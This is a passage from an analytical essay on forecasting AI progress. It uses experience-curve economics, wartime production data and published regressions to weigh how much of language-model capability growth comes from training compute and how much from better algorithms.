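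The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, as illustrative estimates, that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and cumulative training compute grows fivefold. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance then falls at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10, a year, while cumulative training compute grows at ln 5, or 1.61. The exponent is 1.10/1.61 = 0.68, and the apparent learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.68), about 38% per doubling. An analyst would get this figure even if the extra compute had no effect on which ideas researchers had or when they had them.

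Whether efficiency depends on cumulative compute or only on time matters once compute growth changes. Suppose growth in cumulative compute slowed to twofold a year. Efficiency would grow only 1.6-fold a year, or about fourfold in three years, if the 0.68 exponent were causal, but 27-fold over the same three years if efficiency depended only on time.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked Sahal's formula on 62 technologies. They measured m, g and the Wright exponent separately for each technology and found that the exponent was close to m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, confirmed this for 51 technologies with a different statistical method. In their solar data, price fell at a rate of 0.121 a year (m) and cumulative output grew at 0.318 (g), so m/g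 was 0.381, and the fitted exponent was 0.380.

Some of their other exponents are hard to interpret as learning, because a learning rate depends on how fast an industry's cumulative output grew as well as on how fast the industry improved. Milk production, for which they use a measure of performance instead of cost, improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by 0.7%. The fitted exponent of 2.59 implies a learning rate of 83% per doubling of cumulative output, but at that pace a doubling takes about a century. Wind turbines improved faster, by 3.8% a year, but have a learning rate of only 5% because their cumulative output grew so quickly.

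### When demand responds to price

Sahal's algebra treats the growth of output as given, but lower prices usually raise sales. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticised the use of learning curves in energy and climate models partly for this reason. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model in two equations, which in slightly different notation are

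c = c₀·X^(−b)·e^(−ht)

Q = Q₀·c^(−ε)·e^(kt)

In the cost equation, b is the true strength of learning and h is the rate at which cost falls for reasons unrelated to learning. In the demand equation, Q is the quantity people buy when the price equals cost. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and k is the rate at which demand would grow if the price stayed constant.

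If everything grows exponentially, a plot of cost against cumulative output gives

apparent exponent = (h + b·k)/(ε·h + k)

This equals b only if h is zero. If h is positive, the apparent exponent is too large whenever b·ε is less than 1, which steady growth requires. Suppose b is 0.1 (a true learning rate of 7%), cost also falls by 3% a year for unrelated reasons, demand grows by 5% a year at a constant price, and ε is 1. The apparent exponent is then 0.035/0.08 = 0.44, and the apparent learning rate is 26%.

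In the more extreme case where k is zero, sales grow only because the product gets cheaper. The apparent exponent is then 1/ε, whatever the value of b, because the supposed learning curve is actually the demand curve.

Progress also leads AI developers to use more compute, because better models attract customers and investors whose money pays for it. If developers increased their cumulative training compute by 1.46% whenever the compute needed for a given performance fell by 1%, this response alone could produce the exponent of 0.68, since 1/1.46 is 0.68. The same straight line would then reflect efficiency gains driving compute growth.

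Adding a time trend to the regression rarely isolates the effect of experience when the data are smooth. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that including time in Nordhaus's regressions could change the coefficient on experience by more than a factor of ten. A time trend may also fail to remove bias from reverse causation. If an unexpected fall in cost raises sales, and the saving persists, costs and cumulative output will be correlated even after their trends are removed. Thompson simulated a market in which cost depended only on time and persistent random disturbances, and experience-curve regressions still showed an effect of experience.

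### What forecasts can settle

Nagy and colleagues compared six laws by how well they forecast. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later. They used annual data covering 10 to 39 years for each technology.

| Law | What log cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
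| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and past cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, inconsistent errors |

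A typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty, based on the fitted error lines. The technologies differed from each other about ten times as much as the laws did.

Nagy and colleagues take Goddard's weaker short-term forecasts as a sign that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks, which suggests some learning in addition to economies of scale. But annual production seldom fell much in their data, so the data did not test Goddard's law severely. Only one of the six laws combined time and experience and could therefore separate their effects. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is typical of overfitting.

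Wright's law had an advantage over Moore's in these comparisons because its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the same advantage in their hindcasts, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

They also worked out how large the errors should be. Their model relates each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log experience, plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent from year to year, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead is

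σ²·[τ + (τ²/n)·r_f²/(r_p² + v)]

where σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks and n is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. Cumulative output grew at an average rate r_p in the past and will grow at r_f in the future, and v is the variance of its past growth. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the slope exactly, and it shrinks if past growth was uneven.

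With five yearly changes, a ten-year horizon and perfectly steady growth, the brackets contain 10 + 20 = 30. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with a steady drift, and would get the same value for it before allowing for correlated shocks. If the standard deviation of past growth had been as large as its mean, the brackets would contain 10 + 10 = 20. So if Wright's law is true, uneven growth helps to forecast costs from experience.

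Lafond and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from other studies. Alberth found experience curves vastly better than a time trend, but Magee and colleagues, who measured experience by annual patents, found that costs kept falling exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially. The data Lafond and colleagues used come mostly from published experience curves, so technologies that never followed one are probably under-represented. They regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the causal link.

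### Wartime production as an experiment

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, an analyst needs output to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for such changes in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended mainly on what the forces needed in battle. In 1940 contracting officials had twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they had only three, with speed of delivery first and price dropped. Production later levelled off and fell, so it did not follow a smooth exponential path.

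Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. Cumulative output was still rising, so this fits learning better than economies of scale. It also fits a simple time trend, so one product isn't enough to show that experience caused the gain. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company scaled down production, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say this result does not hold generally in their data.

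They assembled three datasets. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft built at particular plants, with some ships and Ford vehicles. The second matches monthly output to an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, using a formerly classified handbook from the National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for branches of the War Department.

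For each dataset they regressed the change in log cost on the change in log cumulative output and a constant. The constant measures how much cost falls each month regardless of output. Correlations between time and experience ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, whereas the correlations among the explanatory variables in Lieberman's chemical data all exceeded 0.9. Their exponents correspond to these learning rates:

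| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Monthly fall due to time | Time's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The effect of experience looked stronger in all three datasets when time was left out, but experience still mattered once time was included. Monthly output had almost no further effect, so economies of scale seem to have been small. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, gives experience and outside progress roughly similar importance.

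The labour data provide the strongest evidence that experience causes the gain, because the estimate barely changes when each series has its own time trend. But they measure hours, not total cost, and plants also acquired more machinery. The contract-price result is much weaker because it depends on seven series and the effect of experience disappears when each has its own trend. The unit-cost data have only two dates per product, so the estimate relies on comparing very different goods.

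Nobody knew how much experience producers had before the war, either. From aggregate records, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated that American factories had made about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. They therefore credited every aircraft model in the unit-cost data with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 made, that was 136 planes. Other assumptions change the split between time and experience, but they say that only implausible assumptions would raise time's share above about 70%.

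Demand depended partly on cost, because an efficient supplier could hope for further orders and the government might prefer the cheaper of two similar planes. Firms also gained little from cutting their costs, because the government renegotiated contract profits afterwards.

Even a perfect split would not identify the mechanism. "Experience" in this regression includes anything that grew with a product's output, such as research on that product. Plants short of capacity may also improve out of necessity, for example by outsourcing or reducing absenteeism, which an analyst could mistake for learning. The factories mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, while AI developers replace their designs with every model, so there is little reason to expect the same split for AI.

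### Years or cumulative investment

Computer chips are an important case for AI, and Moore's law is usually plotted against years. In an informal comparison of semiconductor data up to 2010, years fitted slightly better than cumulative investment, which fitted better than annual revenue plus investment. Lagging investment by three years made no important difference. An AI model drew the plot, so the comparison deserves little weight, but the arguments it prompted are useful.

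Calendar time may fit the data well because progress happens in sequence. Engineers may need to finish one generation of equipment before they can learn what the next requires, and extra money can't shorten every step. Improvements may also get harder to find while better chips help engineers design new chips, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. On this view, calendar time predicts progress well unless investment changes drastically.

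But if a drastic change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should alter it. Time could also predict progress well even if investment caused all of it. For example, if chip makers spent whatever it took to keep to a two-year schedule, transistor density would follow the calendar exactly, and spending would look like a poor predictor because it rose whenever progress became harder.

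Extending the plot beyond 2010 would probably favour cumulative investment, since both investment and progress slowed. But investment may have slowed because Moore's law was ending and further spending looked less worthwhile, so the shared slowdown does not establish which caused the other.

transhumanist_atom_understander suggests a better case for separating investment from production: a period when customers keep buying but manufacturers can't finance new equipment. Production experience would then keep growing while investment stalled. The difficulty is finding data on total investment in a single product. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer that serves more and more users while a shortage of money or chips prevents it from expanding its training.

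### Tests for AI data

For AI, the useful evidence comes from periods when the growth of compute changes. Let m now be the yearly growth rate of efficiency in logarithms, and g the growth rate of cumulative compute. Suppose that independent progress contributes h and experience contributes b·g. Then

before the change: m₁ = h + b·g₁

after the change: m₂ = h + b·g₂

and subtracting gives b = (m₁ − m₂)/(g₁ − g₂).

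For example, suppose cumulative compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency growth slows from threefold to 2.4-fold. Then b is ln(1.25)/ln(2) = 0.32, a learning rate of 20%, and independent progress accounts for 53% of the original efficiency growth. That share would be 93% if efficiency growth slowed to 2.9-fold instead, and 14% if it slowed to 2-fold. The analyst therefore needs precise estimates of efficiency growth before and after the break, and must also assume that h stayed the same.

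AI's advantage over slower-growing industries is that a shock affects the cumulative total almost immediately, because at fivefold annual growth the past year accounts for 80% of all compute used so far. A formula from Lafond and colleagues puts the variation in the growth of cumulative output at about 22% of the variation in the growth of annual output when output grows by 10% a year, and at about 82% when it grows fivefold. But fast growth also makes cumulative and current compute almost the same variable, so this test can show that compute matters but not whether accumulated experience or current scale is responsible.

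Timing can provide further evidence. If compute causes efficiency gains, those gains should slow after compute growth does. Lagged compute doesn't help test this while growth is steady, because last year's cumulative compute is then just this year's divided by a constant. It becomes informative once the growth rate changes. Even then, developers order chips well before they use them and base the orders on the progress they expect, so compute may rise before efficiency does without having caused the improvement.

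A forecasting test should also cover a break. The analyst fits each law to data from before a chosen date, then forecasts a later period in which compute grew at a different rate. If the aim is to test the relationship between compute and capability, the analyst can put the actual compute for that period into Wright's law. A test of practical forecasting should use only a prediction of compute that someone could have made at the time. With five or six yearly observations, comparing one-variable laws is safer than fitting time and compute together and trusting the estimate of how much each contributes.

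The analyst can also run a placebo test, which takes little work, by replacing AI compute with another growing series that could not plausibly have improved language models, such as the world's cumulative solar capacity. If solar capacity grew by 37% a year, its rate in the data above, and AI efficiency tripled each year, the apparent learning rate would be 91%. If the curve based on AI compute fits no better than the solar one, it is poor evidence that compute caused the efficiency gain.

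### Events that could serve as natural experiments

American export controls on AI chips are probably the most promising large event for this test. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and has revised them since. Government policy set the timing, and an analyst could compare the change in efficiency growth among Chinese developers with the change among developers elsewhere over the same period. If the controls halved a developer's cumulative compute and the whole 0.68 exponent were causal, its efficiency would be 38% lower than otherwise, which is about five months of progress if efficiency triples each year.

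The first problem is measuring how much compute the developers lost. They could stockpile chips before a rule took effect, buy slower chips that were still legal, rent computers abroad or obtain chips illegally. They could also adopt methods published by unaffected developers, which would hide part of the effect of losing compute. Scarcity also gives researchers a stronger reason to save compute. If they responded by finding more efficient methods, the regression might make it look as if less compute causes faster progress, when the effect came from a change in what researchers worked on.

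Supply shortages vary more between developers and over time. A factory accident or a delayed grid connection can postpone a data centre for reasons unrelated to research quality. But most shortages arise because demand for AI has surged, often after an advance in capability, so the problem that Nordhaus described applies to them too. Suppliers may also serve their largest customers first, in which case comparing developers with and without chips would partly compare strong companies with weak ones. Delays past delivery dates agreed in advance would be more useful than total purchases, as long as the developer's own decisions did not cause them.

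Training pauses have precise dates, but they tend to be short. At fivefold growth, a two-week halt leaves cumulative compute at most 6% lower than it would have been. Even with an exponent of 0.68, efficiency would be only about 4% lower, which would be very hard to detect. Researchers can also keep developing methods during a halt or move the idle chips to other experiments. If a developer stops training because a new model is unexpectedly capable, capability has caused the change in compute. A long interruption caused by a power failure would be a better test than a longer pause that the developer chose for safety reasons.

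Funders could create cleaner evidence on a smaller scale. If a public computing programme received more suitable applications than it could support, it could award some of its chips by lottery, so that chance determined who got more compute, and track the efficiency gains of winners and losers. Losers might still find chips elsewhere, and each group would read the other's papers, which could blur the difference between them. The result also might not hold for the leading companies, which use far more compute and may see quite different returns.

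## Splitting capability gains between training compute and better methods

Few natural experiments of that kind exist yet, so most estimates come from already released models. Unlike a single industry trend, these releases include large and small models from the same month, so an analyst can compare models that differ in training compute but not in date. The comparison shows roughly how much capability rises with compute, and the analyst attributes the rest of the progress to better methods.

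### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and corrected the scores for random guessing. Their equation, in slightly different notation, is

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

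The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score p, which is 0 at a score of 50% and 2.2 at 90%. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit. C is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the reported figure is 10^23.9 FLOP, which implies about 1.9 trillion tokens.

The coefficient β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period effect δ is the average advantage of later models over earlier ones with the same compute, and it represents methods shared across the field. There are three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last starting in July 2024. The developer effect ν, which Mertens and colleagues call the "secret sauce", is a developer's average advantage over small developers at the same compute. Each of ten major developers has its own ν, and the other developers are grouped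 into medium and large. The term ε covers whatever remains particular to one model.

Leaving out δ would inflate β, because later models have both more compute and better methods. With δ and ν in the equation, β depends mainly on comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same developer and period. β is still too high if a developer also gives its largest model the best data, and too low if it uses a large model to help train its small ones, because the small ones then perform better than their own compute would explain.

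An effect in log-odds means little on its own, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into a compute multiplier M, the factor by which compute would have to rise to produce the same gain. Setting β·log₁₀(M) equal to δ gives

M = 10^(δ/β)

They estimate β at 0.789 and the effect of the last period at 0.692, so M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the last. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. But the effect of the middle period is already 0.702, so on these estimates all the shared progress came in the first half of that time.

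The same conversion gives DeepSeek a multiplier of 2.3 and Microsoft one of 60.5, relative to small developers. OpenAI's is about 10, but the range within two standard errors of that estimate runs from 0.2 to about 600. Models from the same developer also differ widely. Among the ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile of ε use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues then use Shapley values to split R², the share of the variation in log-odds that the regression explains. Like the even split of solar savings described earlier, this method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors can enter the calculation. Suppose that compute alone explains 50% of the variation, release period alone 20%, and the two together 55%. Compute adds 50 points if it enters first and 35 if it enters second, so its Shapley share is the average,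 42.5 points. Release period gets the remaining 12.5 of the 55 points.

In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, model-specific differences explain 47%, and developer effects explain most of the remaining fifth. These shares describe differences between models, not progress over time. Compute would explain less in a sample with a narrower range of compute, even with the same β. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

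### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

Progress at the frontier needs a separate calculation. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. In log-odds, this is a rise of 2.54, from −0.84 to 1.70. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and raises a score of 50% to 69%, or one of 90% to 95%. A 5,000-fold increase in compute is 3.7 factors of ten, so it adds about 2.9. The 7.5-fold shared progress adds 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3. The total is 3.9, which is 1.3 more than the actual gain. The model-specific effects account for the difference, which would mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and Llama 2 70B was efficient by Meta's.

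The headline result is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. The underlying figures, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, are shares of each model's own level in log-odds, not shares of the gain between the two models. They depend on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, the scale of a tiny model. Starting at 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

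Compute's contribution is 115% of the gain because negative model effects cancel part of it. A more useful figure leaves out the developer and model effects. Compute then provides 2.9 of the 3.6 points that come from compute and shared progress, or 81%.

Well below the frontier, methods matter much more. In early 2023, the major-developer model that reached a score of 15% with the least training compute was Google's Flan UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the sample it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress offset 0.7 points of the log-odds lost to lower compute, and Nvidia's advantage over Google offset 0.8. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. Some of this reduction may only be a shift of compute to other models, because the developer effects include the use of larger "teacher" models and the formula leaves out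 the compute used to train them.

### How far to trust the frontier result

Estimates of this split at the frontier depend on compute figures for a few models, which their developers mostly keep secret. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe these estimates as subject to substantial uncertainty.

Other evidence suggests a much lower figure for GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. That implies about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be about 10^26 FLOP.

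Cost provides another check. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses around $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training. It puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million, which Epoch AI expects is slightly more than the cost of training GPT-4.5. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $500 million buys 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that price, 10^27.6 FLOP would have cost about $5.5 billion.

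The slope is also uncertain. β is only 0.467 in the half of the major developers' models with more training compute. The table shows how the 2.54-point gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 divides under each slope and each compute figure, without refitting the regression.

| β | GPT-4.5's compute | From compute | Shared progress | Developer | Model-specific | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
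| 0.789 | 10^27.6 FLOP | 2.92 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −1.34 | 115% |
| 0.789 | 10^26 FLOP | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.08 | 65% |
| 0.467 | 10^27.6 FLOP | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.69 | 68% |
| 0.467 | 10^26 FLOP | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 39% |

The model-specific effect almost disappears with the lower compute figure and the main slope. GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient only because its compute was overestimated. At 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, compute's share in the second row would be 83%. Overestimating the compute of the best models also flattens the slope. Correcting the estimates would raise β, so the last row is probably too low.

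Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and again found that compute was the main driver. The best late model is then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2% and 10^25.8 FLOP. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 10^25.8 FLOP for all 671 billion parameters, but 10^24.5 for the 37 billion used per token. On the lower figure, compute explains about a quarter of the gain over Llama 2 70B. The published breakdown for this comparison also contains an error, because it lists a total gain of 2.5 points when the two scores imply 1.8 and the listed parts add up to 1.2.

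The estimate of shared progress varies with the sample too. Applying M = 10^(δ/β) to the other published regressions gives 2.2 for the major developers alone, 1.7 for the smaller half of their models, and 51 for the larger half. The period effects used for the first two estimates are not statistically significant. The 809 models are also not fully independent, since most are versions of 211 base models.

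Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to do so. When they included the models, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. The formula also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The data end in March 2025, so they cover only the beginning of the period in which developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

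The result depends less on the choice of benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute accounted for 75% of the early frontier model's level and 73% of the late one's. Shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Some developers had probably trained specifically for mathematics.

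### Time horizons and a slowdown in compute

A different method uses METR's time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. If the relationship is a power law with exponent γ, growth rates in logarithms obey

growth of Y = γ·(growth of C + growth of A)

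An analyst who knows γ and the growth of Y and C can solve for the growth of A. To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. They estimated γ at about 0.454, so multiplying effective compute by ten makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

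A time horizon that doubles in a little under seven months grows by about 1.25 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.454, the horizon's log growth per unit of log growth in effective compute, gives 2.75 a year for effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Taking 4.4-fold, or 1.48 in logarithms, leaves 1.27 for algorithms, close to their own estimate of 1.265, or 3.5-fold a year. On these figures, algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon and training compute for 54%.

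The 95% confidence interval for algorithmic growth runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. With the same compute growth, algorithms' share of the gains could be anywhere from 31% to 71%. The estimate of γ rests on only two model families, and their horizons level off somewhat at the largest sizes. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses a large budget inefficiently. After an adjustment for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within families, up from 91%.

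Whitfill and colleagues also forecast what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They add a second equation in which algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, halving their growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than if the simple trend continued. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

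Better algorithms directly provide 46% of the growth, but under the model's second equation all algorithmic improvements come from experiment compute, so compute is ultimately responsible for all of the growth. Halving compute growth would therefore slow the growth of the time horizon by 50%. If algorithms instead kept improving at the same rate regardless of compute, the slowdown would be 27%. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour contributes to algorithms and keeps growing, and found a slowdown of about 45%.

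*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, takes a middle view. It forecasts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will make up for part of the loss. Splitting past growth between compute and algorithms can't settle which of these forecasts is right, because the split doesn't show whether algorithms would have improved as fast with less compute.

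### Earlier estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the source of the 16-month doubling time given earlier, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used existing code to train a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the operations each needed. This method required almost no statistical modelling. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

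This measurement depends on how the models were trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Adjusting the size of the training steps more smoothly often raised the newer models' measured efficiency two- to four-fold. Hernandez and Brown combined the efficiency gain with a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Methods therefore contributed a factor of 25, or 20% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

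For language models, the standard historical estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text, and added time to a scaling law:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−at) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−bt)

L is loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. A and B are constants, and β is the exponent for data. The exponential terms make each parameter and each token more effective every year. Effective model size, for example, doubles every (α/a)·ln 2 years. Combining the two sources of progress gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain in compute efficiency a year.

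A slightly faster combined estimate of algorithmic progress implies that better algorithms were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis of the fitted losses attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, depending on which models are compared. Compute's share was 81% for the step from a 2012 network to GPT-3.

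Ho and Besiroglu's team warned that nobody had directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and that compute and algorithms had improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found far smaller gains at small scale, because some methods help only in large training runs. The equation also treats all developers as equally good at any one time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could heavily bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

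### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to get a longer series than any single benchmark provides. Its equation assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. The equation can then place models that took different tests on one scale, as long as enough other models link the tests. The ECI uses the same approach but a different numerical scale.

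They related capability to the natural logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k·ln F + b

The slope k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. As in the time-horizon study, the estimate of k comes from families of models with a fixed training method, here the first Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, whose average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Total frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods provided about 54% of the gain.

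The estimates differ across the three families, however. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues (2025) do not explain Llama 3.1's low value and are suspicious of it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It was written by the governance team at MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis measures catch-up progress, which is how much the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability falls over time. It combines compute estimates from Epoch AI with scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and fits a line through the record-setting models at each capability level.

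The median line falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines falls 60-fold, but the weights are subjective. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, says they favour higher capabilities, partly because recent data on very weak models are missing, as developers now seldom make or test them. The analysis's final forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone study, agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

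### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists these results. The shares are on a logarithmic scale. The ranges are confidence intervals, except in the last two rows, where they cover different model families and different ways of averaging.

| Measure of capability | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 80% |
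| Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 58% |
| MMLU-Pro, typical model | 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | 81%, using the published compute figures |
| METR time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | 54% |
| 38 benchmarks combined | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 46% |
| Least compute for a given index score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Does not apply |

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are very sensitive to k, the return to compute. In the Rosetta Stone equation, the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(G/k) divided by the yearly growth of compute, where G is the yearly gain in capability. With G at 0.55 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a k of 0.20 gives a gain of 3.5-fold, 0.168 gives 5.9-fold, and 0.12 gives 22-fold. Researchers usually have only three or four models per family to estimate k from. Pooling models from different years provides more data, but it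 tends to overestimate k and underestimate progress in methods, because later models have better methods as well as more compute.

Catch-up estimates are higher partly because they measure progress in matching an existing model with less compute. A developer doing this can copy published methods, train on a larger model's output and concentrate on known weaknesses, whereas a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. The 60-fold figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly a capability will spread than of how quickly the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing.

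Selection also raises catch-up estimates. The record for least compute always belongs to an unusually efficient model, and the more models developers release, the more efficient the record holder will be. Suppose model efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. The best of 100 models will on average be about four times as efficient as the best of 10, even if average methods have not improved.

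The definition of "methods" also varies. Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most of the gain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, yet the two models' designs don't look nearly that different. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another, kept 97% of the larger BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold if an analyst counts only DistilBERT's own training, and no gain if BERT's training is counted too.

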